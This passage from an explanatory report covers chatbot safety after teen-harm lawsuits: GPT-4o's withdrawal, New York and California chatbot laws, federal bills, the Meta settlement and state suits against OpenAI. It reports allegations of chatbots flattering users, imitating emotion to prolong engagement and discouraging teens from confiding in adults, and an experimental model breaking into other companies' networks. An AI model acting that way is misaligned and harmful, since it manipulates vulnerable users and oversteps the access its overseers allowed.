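The rollback, the new sycophancy tests, the break reminders and the launch of GPT-5 all came before the Raine suit. Parental controls, distress routing, age prediction and Trusted Contact came after it, but the suit may not have caused them all. OpenAI said it had started building tools for families earlier in 2025, and it had been consulting clinicians before the Raines sued. It also credited the attorneys general of California and Delaware with helping inform its parental controls.

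There is better evidence that legal and public pressure affected the timing. OpenAI wrote on 26 August that it had planned to say more about users in distress after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had persuaded it to do so immediately. The next month it released parental controls and alerts, both of which the Raines had asked the court to order. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025) also discussed the new features in the context of their suit. The suit probably sped up work already under way and led OpenAI to put measures for teenagers first. OpenAI released the alert for adults more than seven months after the one for parents.

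### The final withdrawal

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days' notice after Altman had promised "plenty of notice". The company's reasons were that newer models now offered more of the warmth and creative help that GPT-4o's supporters wanted, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

That figure probably understates the demand, because free users had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August. It could also represent a lot of people, since Willison had put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million the previous summer and 0.1% of that would be 700,000, though fewer would use it on any one day.

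OpenAI didn't mention the lawsuits in its announcement, even though seven plaintiffs had blamed GPT-4o for deaths and delusions three months earlier. Like Character.AI when it banned open-ended chat for minors, OpenAI had legal reasons not to link its decision to the lawsuits. But it had tried to remove GPT-4o before the Raines sued, and it retired several other old models on the same day. It would probably have withdrawn GPT-4o eventually without the lawsuits, but they may have made it less willing to wait.

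The retirement again upset some users. ARY News' *OpenAI officially retires GPT-4o and legacy models* (2026) described people grieving on Reddit, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) noted that some had become attached to its people-pleasing style. This time OpenAI did not bring the model back, but it said feedback from GPT-4o's supporters during the earlier protest had directly shaped the personalities of its replacements, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users can now choose a "Friendly" style and adjust the chatbot's warmth.

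OpenAI kept offering GPT-4o through its API, which lets other companies build a model into their own software, after removing it from ChatGPT. A Chinese news article, 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), reported that the original May 2024 version would leave the API on 23 October 2026. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), GPT-4o itself will follow on 14 January 2027, eleven months after it left ChatGPT.

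The same Chinese article described a campaign called Keep4o that was still active in October. One supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, without its training data or methods. Anyone with suitable computers could then run GPT-4o indefinitely. OpenAI would no longer have to maintain the model, but it could no longer correct or withdraw it either.

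## The first chatbot safety laws: New York, California and the federal proposals

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors and OpenAI's parental controls were voluntary, but in 2025 state legislators began to require some safeguards. New York included the first requirements in its state budget in May, less than seven months after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, and California passed a longer law that autumn. Both states passed much stricter laws in 2026, while Congress debated several bills and appears to have passed none of them.

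### New York's first law

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and protects users of any age. It covers "AI companions", which Mitrani describes in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* as systems that hold sustained, personalised conversations simulating a human relationship.

Companies have two main duties. The New York State Senate's *Section 1701 Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires them to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and for referring the user to a crisis service. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires them to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues. The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $15,000 a day.

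These duties are modest. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT repeatedly urged Adam Raine to seek help, so a duty to make referrals might have changed little in his case.

### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer-service bots, some business tools, narrowly limited video-game characters and simple voice assistants, but not general assistants such as ChatGPT.

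The operator, meaning whoever offers the chatbot to Californians, has these duties:

- **For all users:** disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. The operator must also publish and follow a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. It may not offer the chatbot without one.
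- **For users it knows are minors:** say that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and sexual encouragement.
- **From 1 July 2027:** report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on its protocols and the number of crisis referrals it made.

The extra safeguards for minors apply only when an operator "knows" that a user is a minor. ZwillGen, a law firm, points out that the law doesn't explain when an operator knows a user's age. A child who claims to be an adult may get none of these safeguards.

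SB 243 includes a private right of action, which lets injured people sue a company themselves without waiting for a state agency to act. They can seek a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

Suppose a company knows a girl is 15 and lets her chat for seven hours without a reminder on each of 20 evenings. She develops a sleep disorder, and treatment costs $12,000. The company owed her two reminders an evening, so it missed 40. If a court counts each missed reminder as a violation, she can recover $40,000. If it counts one violation per evening, she can recover $20,000, and if it treats the whole period as a single violation, she can recover the $12,000 treatment cost. The law doesn't specify which count is right. She would also have to prove that the missing reminders caused her injury, which the company could dispute by pointing to other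 causes of sleep problems in teenagers.

The minimum payment matters most for injuries that would otherwise be too small to justify a lawsuit. In a death case, actual damages would normally far exceed the minimum. The law could still help bereaved families, because they could base a claim on a missing protocol without first persuading a court that a chatbot is a product. SB 243 also leaves companies' duties under other laws intact, whereas the cigarette labelling law of 1969 blocked many claims that smokers might have brought.

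### What legislators cut from SB 243

State senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker introduced SB 243 in January 2025, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. Garcia campaigned for it and testified at hearings in Sacramento. The Senate passed it 28 to 5, and it reached the governor in September.

By then SB 243 had lost its strongest check on companies, a requirement for regular third-party audits. The requirement was in an early version published by LegiPlex and was still there in mid-July, as the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) shows. TechNet, an industry group, later wrote that legislators had removed it after companies explained the costs and the risk of exposing confidential information.

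The early version also required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts. The final law requires them to report only how often they sent a crisis referral. If a company's software flagged 1,000 users and its chatbot referred 600 of them to a crisis line, the public would learn of the 600 referrals but not the other 400 flagged users. The gap between detection and referral is central to the Raines' case, in which the family alleges that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of their son's messages.

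James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the weakened law "basically a Nothing Burger", Newsday reported. OpenAI praised it.

### The stricter bill that Newsom vetoed

Common Sense Media had sponsored Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's rival bill, AB 1064. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) describes a first draft that would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children, along with social scoring and some facial recognition. The state Senate narrowed the bill to companion chatbots and the most harmful kinds of behaviour.

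The final version would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to children if it was "foreseeably capable" of certain conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or violence, or having sexually explicit exchanges. Legislators passed it in September 2025, and Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243. He called such interactions abhorrent, but said the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He promised to work on a new bill the next year.

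Technology companies had lobbied hard for the veto. In a letter, an industry coalition complained that the bill's definitions were vague and its knowledge standards unreasonable (CCIA, 2025). Companies also argued that the bill would deprive children of AI tutors and programs that could detect early signs of dyslexia, according to a news story republished by FIPA, a Canadian privacy group. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign".

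Newsom's objection may be right despite the lobbying. Language models produce varied and unpredictable text, so a developer can make harmful replies rare but can hardly show that its model is incapable of producing one. A careful company might well have responded by excluding minors, as Character.AI did voluntarily two weeks later.

### Adam's Law

OpenAI and Common Sense Media then each proposed a ballot measure, since Californians can vote directly on proposed laws. Early in 2026 they agreed to back a joint measure instead. A coalition of child safety and civil society groups objected to its content and origins. Children Now, an advocacy group, found "numerous loopholes" in it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The sponsors halted the campaign, and legislators used the measure as the starting point for two bills.

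California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, among 13 bills on children's online safety. It is officially named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. OpenAI supported the bill, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*.

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) addresses much of what the Raines allege. A chatbot's operator must take reasonable measures to stop it from encouraging a child's emotional reliance, flattering the child excessively or discouraging the child from confiding in an adult. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. The Raines say their son was averaging 3.7 hours a day.

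Companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. If a conversation shows serious self-harm or a risk of it, they must also keep a record of the conversation for at least three years, which would preserve evidence for families who sue.

This law also became weaker as it moved through the legislature. In June the bill required companies to alert a parent with a linked account within 12 hours of detecting a substantial risk. Under the final law, a company that faces a credible and imminent threat can either notify a parent whose account is linked or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher reported that the law requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the text allows either response. A company must tell a parent, where practicable, once it knows that conversations with the chatbot led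 a child to serious self-harm or death.

The audit requirement changed from every year to every two years, with the first audit due by 2029. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. This exemption would presumably cover whoever runs Character.AI after its bankruptcy.

The right to sue privately is narrower than under SB 243. A child must have suffered actual harm, and emotional harm counts only if the distress is serious. There is no minimum payment. Families can still sue under SB 243 over a missing suicide protocol.

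The new law also seems to create a six-month gap in protections for children. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including break reminders, but its replacements don't begin until 1 July 2027. California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, so for the first half of 2027 companies would apparently have no duty under either law to remind a child to take a break. The suicide protocol would remain compulsory.

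### New York's second law

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) goes further, listing 12 "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 28 October 2026, almost five months after the Assembly passed it unanimously.

| | California: Adam's Law | New York: S. 9051-B |
|---|---|---|
| **Starts** | Main duties on 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
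| **Chatbots covered** | Companion chatbots, as SB 243 defines them | Almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive replies |
| **Flattery** | Reasonable measures against excessive praise | Banned |
| **Memory of past chats** | Off by default, with exceptions for safety and some older teenagers | No use of personal or health information from earlier sessions |
| **Time limits** | One hour per session and two per day, unless a parent changes them | None |
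| **Who can sue** | Public prosecutors, injured children and their parents | Attorney general |
| **Penalties** | Up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation, $15,000 if intentional | Up to $25,000 per violation |

New York's list also bars a chatbot from suggesting that it is human or has feelings, and from presenting anything as its own opinion. Courts can order a company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm trained on that data.

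Some of these bans could make a chatbot less safe. Read literally, New York's law would stop OpenAI from using ChatGPT's new safety summaries with minors, because the summaries contain information about a user's mental health from earlier sessions. The law also prohibits unprompted questions about a user's emotions, so a chatbot might have to wait for a withdrawn teenager to raise the subject. California's law avoids the first problem by exempting information needed for the child's safety. New York's attorney general can issue regulations, which might resolve these conflicts.

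Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum expects California's and New York's approaches to influence states whose legislatures reconvene in 2027, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills by August. Companies have pressed states for wording that would exempt some of their main products, according to *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026).

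### Congress and the attempts to override state laws

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from bereaved parents, including Garcia and Matthew Raine, on 16 September 2025. Six weeks later senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act. It would ban AI companions for minors, require companies to verify users' ages, and make it a crime to offer minors a companion that solicits sexual conduct or encourages suicide.

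Senators introduced several less restrictive alternatives in the summer of 2026. The SAFE KIDS Act, from John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would set national rules on child safety, privacy and parental control (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*). A bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romance with children (News 12, 2026, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*). Rick Scott proposed stopping children from using AI as a therapist (Arcand, 2026, *Proposal Aims to Prevent Children From Using AI As a Therapist*).

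Congress could also override the states' laws, because federal law prevails where the two conflict. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators negotiated a compromise that would have exempted child-safety laws unless they burdened AI systems too heavily. The compromise collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision.

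In December 2025, President Trump tried an executive order instead. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to draft a law overriding them. The order said the draft should leave child-safety laws alone, but it didn't exempt those laws from the task force's challenges. An executive order can't repeal a state law.

In late October 2026, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. Congress does not appear to have passed a chatbot safety law or a general override of state laws since then, so the state laws stand.

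### Did the lawsuits produce the laws?

Garcia's suit could have prompted both of the 2025 laws. She sued in October 2024, California's bill followed in January 2025, and a New York bill on AI companions followed in March. She also campaigned for the California bill, SB 243, which is stronger evidence of a connection than the timing. In New York, the evidence for a link is mostly the timing.

Adam Raine's death in April 2025 came too late to inspire either bill, but according to Tech.co, it brought more public attention to SB 243, as did leaked Meta documents that reportedly described "romantic" chats between the company's chatbot and children. Despite this attention, the audit requirement that was in the bill in July was gone by the time the bill passed, shortly after Raine's parents sued.

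Adam's Law has the clearest connection to a lawsuit. Although a death can inspire legislation without a lawsuit, the public knows what ChatGPT wrote to Adam largely because his parents put it in a complaint. In a statement from the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026), Bauer-Kahan said that what happened to Adam was "not an edge case; it is a warning". According to a California State Senate press release, families worked alongside the sponsors throughout.

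In New York, supporters of the second law cited the Character.AI settlements, and Gioino (2026) reported in *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'* that Hochul spoke of "too many tragic incidents". But California's legislative analysts noted that the law built on the language of AB 1064, which legislators had drafted before the settlements and before the Raines sued. Hochul also had a political incentive, as she was running for re-election and Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) described reining in large technology companies as a key part of her campaign.

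The lawsuits therefore probably did more to get these laws passed than to shape their content. The suits supplied evidence, witnesses and urgency. Legislators took much of the content from advocacy groups and earlier bills, and companies persuaded them to remove some of it.

### Objections and replies

Free speech is the main legal objection. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, joined industry in opposing an early version of SB 243, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)*. A draft of Adam's Law included a ban on excessive sycophancy. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that the ban was too vague to follow and might violate the First Amendment.

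The Assembly committee's staff replied that a language model has no speech rights of its own. They argued that a company publishing a statement passes on a message a person chose, whereas a model generates text that nobody chose in advance. They conceded that restricting a model could still infringe people's rights, and that courts are only beginning to consider the question. But they thought the bill mostly covered content that an adult could be held liable for saying to a child.

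That defence works well for bans on encouraging suicide or sexual conduct, but much less well for bans on praise, opinions or expressions of feeling, which adults may lawfully offer children. New York's broader list therefore looks more vulnerable in court. Gluck, who does not oppose regulation, also questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

Age checks raise a different problem, because companies have to identify minors to protect them, which can mean collecting sensitive information from everyone. Ambrose considers age verification an ineffective idea borrowed from social media regulation and prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards. Both states tried to limit the intrusion. New York requires at least one method that doesn't depend on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous, and it requires companies to delete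 the data immediately afterwards. California relies mainly on an age range that a parent enters when setting up a child's device. Companies there can also skip the check and give every user the protections meant for children. These measures reduce the intrusion, but a child with an adult's device could still get past California's check.

Restrictions could also take away support that some teenagers value. The committee's analysis quotes research in which users describe companion chatbots as comforting, always available and free of judgement. Adam's Law allows chatbots to give children information about abuse, neglect and bullying. A parent can relax the default limits, but they stay fixed if no parent links an account. The EFF's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) makes a related complaint about another federal bill. For a neglected teenager who has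 nobody else to talk to, being limited to two hours a day may be a real loss. But the same teenager is unlikely to have an adult who would notice if the conversations became dangerous.

TechNet argued that California was moving too fast. When the committee considered Adam's Law, SB 243 had been in force for only six months, and nobody had evidence of whether it was working. Legislators could answer that the first reports weren't due for another year and that children were using the chatbots in the meantime. Those reports will include referral counts and descriptions of protocols, but they won't show whether fewer users came to harm.

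## State and federal enforcement: from social media companies to AI companies

While legislators were writing new rules for chatbots, state attorneys general began suing AI companies under existing consumer protection laws. The method came from the litigation over social media. Some of the lawyers in the private chatbot cases came from that litigation too. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented Megan Garcia and several of the plaintiffs suing OpenAI, had started by suing social media companies, including Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

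### How plaintiffs got past Section 230

In January 2022 the center filed one of the first suits of this kind, for a Connecticut mother whose 11-year-old daughter had died by suicide after heavy use of Instagram and Snapchat. The lawyers blamed the design of the apps because a suit over users' posts would probably have failed under Section 230.

An appeals court had opened this route in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men had died when their car crashed at more than 100 miles an hour, shortly after one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Their parents argued that the filter encouraged reckless driving. The court held that Section 230 did not apply because the claim concerned Snap's conduct as a product designer. Snap could have removed the filter without changing anything its users published.

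In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal social media cases, let plaintiffs pursue claims about weak age checks and weak parental controls. But she held that Section 230 blocked claims about recommendation algorithms and the lack of default time limits, because fixing those would change how a platform publishes users' posts.

States had a second way around Section 230. The law offers a company little protection for statements it wrote itself, such as assurances to parents that its app is safe.

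### The verdicts of March 2026 and the Meta settlement

A group of attorneys general announced an investigation of Meta in November 2021, and 42 of them sued in October 2023. New Mexico filed its own suit that December.

New Mexico's case reached a jury first. On 24 March 2026 jurors in Santa Fe found that Meta had misled the public about safety and taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience. They imposed $375 million in civil penalties. State law allows up to $5,000 per violation, so that sum implies at least 75,000 violations. In August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harm to young people.

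The day after the Santa Fe verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman who had used their platforms since childhood. It awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive damages, and assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility. The verdict concerned injury to one person and came more than four years after the Connecticut suit. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts, and Google said it would appeal the Los Angeles one. No appeals court appears to have ruled yet.

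The larger group of states went to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presenting the first case. Meta settled eight days later, two years and ten months after the states sued. The states had argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement* (2026).

Reports give different totals for the settlement because it has several parts. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) describes a main agreement worth up to $17.1 billion and a separate one with Texas worth more than $1 billion. Meta guaranteed $12 billion of the main agreement. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) says the company will pay that amount over ten years. Meta owes the remaining $5 billion or so only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap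 accept similar restrictions and payments. Even so, this seems to be the largest state consumer protection settlement outside tobacco, according to an expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026).

Meta must also change its products. Teenagers will generally get no more than two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, list other requirements:

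- Meta must hide like counts from teenagers by default and let them choose a feed that isn't personalised.
- It must remove certain filters that imitate cosmetic procedures.
- Within a year, it must be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart, to set levels of accuracy.
- An independent auditor will have access to its staff, systems and internal data.

The settlement includes default time limits, even though Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that private plaintiffs could not sue over the lack of such limits. A company can agree to more than a court could have ordered after a trial. The limits will bind Meta, whereas Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors was only company policy.

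The settlement does not restrict infinite scroll, and the states apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, so parents may never see the data. It also does not resolve the suits by individuals and school districts. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The agreement needed Gonzalez Rogers's approval, and it is unclear whether she has given it.

Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the deal was a warning to AI developers that they would not have five to seven years to work out their approach to children. By then, several states had turned their attention to chatbots.

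### Inquiries, warning letters and the first state suit

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened its inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test for harm to children, limit children's use and make money from users' engagement. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can be slow. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report almost four years later. It does not appear to have published any findings on chatbots.

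The attorneys general started with letters. In August 2025, 44 of them warned AI companies that they would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children. Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Massachusetts and West Virginia led a second multistate letter in December. In *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*, a press release about the December letter, Iowa's attorney general accused the companies of luring children into addiction. The letters have no legal force, but they make it harder for a company to claim later that it didn't know about a danger.

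Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, just after the company agreed to settle with Garcia and four other families. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), this was the first state action against an AI chatbot, and the complaint focused partly on the app's human-like design. The families' settlements could not prevent the state's suit, because private plaintiffs can give up only their own claims.

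Kentucky's case does not appear to have reached a judgment, and Character Technologies' bankruptcy in October has reduced what the state can hope to collect. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company but usually doesn't stop a state from enforcing its consumer protection laws. To collect any money, however, the state has to join the other creditors.

OpenAI faces a much broader investigation. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served the company with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states on 12 June 2026. OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the states' concerns seriously (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). The investigation of Meta took almost two years to lead to a lawsuit, so the absence of a joint suit so far is weak evidence of how this one will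 end.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, became the first state attorney general to sue OpenAI. He also named Altman as a defendant. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by responding "Not so" to OpenAI's web page for parents.

The first of Florida's three main accusations is deception. OpenAI has advertised that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", and it describes safety as core to its mission. Florida alleges that the company knew ChatGPT often gave false or dangerous information, and that it undermined its safety testing in pursuit of profit. The state also objects to advertisements that promote ChatGPT for help with health care, farming and other complex tasks without mentioning that it makes mistakes.

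Florida's second accusation is that ChatGPT harms people, especially minors. The state cites the deaths of Adam Raine and of a Texas teenager who took a fatal combination of drugs, and the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It also alleges addiction and cognitive decline among teenagers. Some of this evidence is weaker than the state suggests. One study it cites found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, but lonely people may use it more. The state also says ChatGPT "never refused" to discuss suicide with Adam, although his parents say in their complaint that the chatbot sometimes resisted and offered crisis resources.

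The third accusation concerns OpenAI's collection of children's data. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a company to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, if it knows the user's age or aims its service at children. Florida estimates that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. It alleges that OpenAI starts collecting their data as soon as they begin typing, even if they have no account, and that children can open an account by entering a false date of birth.

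OpenAI could reply that it introduced age prediction more than four months before the suit. It could also deny having the knowledge the federal law requires. Florida relies partly on widespread news reports that children use chatbots to show that knowledge, but a court might want evidence that OpenAI knew about particular children.

Florida divides these accusations into ten legal claims. Four fall under its consumer protection law, and the others include negligence, design defect, failure to warn and public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms the health of the community as a whole. The state wants:

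- a permanent order against the allegedly deceptive and unfair practices, including any failure to warn of ChatGPT's risks
- a ban on collecting data from children under 13 without notice to parents and their consent
- penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation
- damages, including punitive damages

The case has moved slowly. Breckenridge (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* that the case was in federal court by July and that Florida had asked to return it to state court. Florida had used the children's privacy law only as evidence of unfairness under state law and had expressly disclaimed any federal claim. Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge returned the case in September. By then three and a half months had passed, and no court appears to have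 considered whether Florida's claims were valid.

On 28 September Uthmeier went much further and asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing AI models without guardrails set by a third party, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Sutton (2026) reported in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* that the request cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had broken into other organisations' servers. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

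Florida prosecutors are also conducting a criminal investigation. It began after they reviewed the Florida State gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

### Why deception can be easier to prove than a death

Under Florida law, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. The state doesn't have to identify a parent who believed a particular advertisement or prove what caused anyone's suicide. But for its negligence claims, Florida has to prove that OpenAI's carelessness caused the injuries.

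Suppose a company advertises that it alerts parents whenever a child mentions self-harm, but its records show that it does so only 60% of the time. A state could build a strong deception case from the advertisement and the records. A bereaved family would also have to show that the company sent no alert about their child, that an alert would have reached them in time, and that they could have prevented the death. The company could cite the child's medical history against the family's claim, but that history would be irrelevant to whether the advertisement was true.

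Penalties also don't require proof of each injury. If 50,000 Florida parents saw a misleading promise and a court counted each one as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. OpenAI would certainly dispute that way of counting, but the New Mexico verdict shows how large the total can become.

OpenAI still has defences. Courts often treat vague praise as advertising talk that no reasonable person relies on, and a statement that safety is core to a company's mission may qualify. "Helps keep teens safe by default" is more specific, but "helps" is not a guarantee.

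Deception claims are also limited as a way to correct harm, because a company can stop misleading people by changing its advertisements without changing its product. This is one reason for Florida to include claims about ChatGPT's design, even though those are harder to prove.

### The eight state suits of October 2026

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states had the same lawyers and that their complaints contained large identical passages. Matthew Bergman, who founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, called the lawsuits the most significant coordinated state action against an AI company so far, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

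The states again mainly accuse OpenAI of promising safety it didn't deliver. They point to the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and warnings from whistleblowers. They say GPT-4o and other models used sycophancy and imitated emotion to keep people talking. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, which Montana says breaks its privacy law.

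Each state emphasizes different allegations. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities. Idaho alleges a "plausible threat of civilizational collapse", which will be much harder to support with evidence than the allegation of a misleading age rating. Consumer protection laws generally let states seek penalties and court orders to stop the conduct.

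The suits also cover harm unrelated to companionship. In July an experimental OpenAI model broke into several computer networks, including those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Fifteen state attorneys general (2026) wrote to Altman about it on 3 August. They wanted OpenAI to stop such tests until it could show it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Alabama, one of the 15, issued a subpoena three weeks later. Six of the 15 were among the states that sued in October, and Iowa's suit includes a separate claim about testing autonomous agents. A state lawsuit came only about three months after the break-in, partly because the states were already preparing to deal with OpenAI over chatbots.

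OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system could be perfect. It said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). On the rogue agents, OpenAI said it was reviewing its models' behaviour and had found nothing else close to the July incident.

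Fortune noted that all the alleged harm may predate August, when OpenAI introduced its version of ChatGPT for teenagers. That would help OpenAI argue against a new court order, but it wouldn't excuse any earlier deception. The states replied that the current version may be no safer. A week before they sued, Common Sense Media said some of that version's protections didn't work as intended.

Far fewer states have sued OpenAI than sued Meta in 2023, and seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. But a Democrat leads the 42-state investigation, so officials in both parties are concerned about ChatGPT. The eight cases are at an early stage, and no court appears to have ruled on whether their claims can proceed. British Columbia also sued OpenAI in September.

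### Do these suits make policy without a legislature?

Critics object that attorneys general are using lawsuits to write rules that no legislature has passed. After the Meta settlement, the technology newsletter Platformer argued that Congress should decide whether apps may send teenagers late-night notifications. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* said Google and TikTok could either pay about $5.3 billion and change their designs or be sued. When potential penalties are that large, a company may accept terms it could have defeated in court.

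The objection is stronger because courts have blocked, on First Amendment grounds, several state laws restricting minors' use of social media. Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *A view from DC* that the Meta settlement advanced a framework that lawmakers "long sought but could not require". Supporters may see that as the settlement's main achievement, but it also means that the states obtained some rules by agreement that judges might have struck down if they had been passed as laws.

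Legislatures authorised these suits when they passed broad bans on unfair and deceptive conduct. They made the bans broad because they could not predict every new way to mislead people, and they gave attorneys general, most of whom are elected, the job of enforcing them. Judges decide disputed cases, and a legislature that dislikes the result can change the law. Congress has had plenty of time to write rules for chatbots.

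Lawsuits can also lead to legislation. Calvert (2026) argued in *Why Regulate Chatbots?* that whether Florida wins or loses, its case shows lawmakers which problems might need a statute and gives other plaintiffs a model to copy.

The answer is most convincing for deception, since companies have long known that they may not mislead customers. It is less convincing for public nuisance, a concept so vague that companies have little idea in advance of what they must do. It is least convincing for Florida's request to control how OpenAI develops new models, because a judge in one Florida county would be setting the conditions for building models that serve people everywhere.

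## Whether the changes reduced harm

Both companies had changed their products by late 2026, but it is much harder to show that fewer people came to harm as a result. Most of the evidence concerns what chatbots write to people who seem distressed, and very little of it covers what happened to those people afterward.

### OpenAI's count of users in distress

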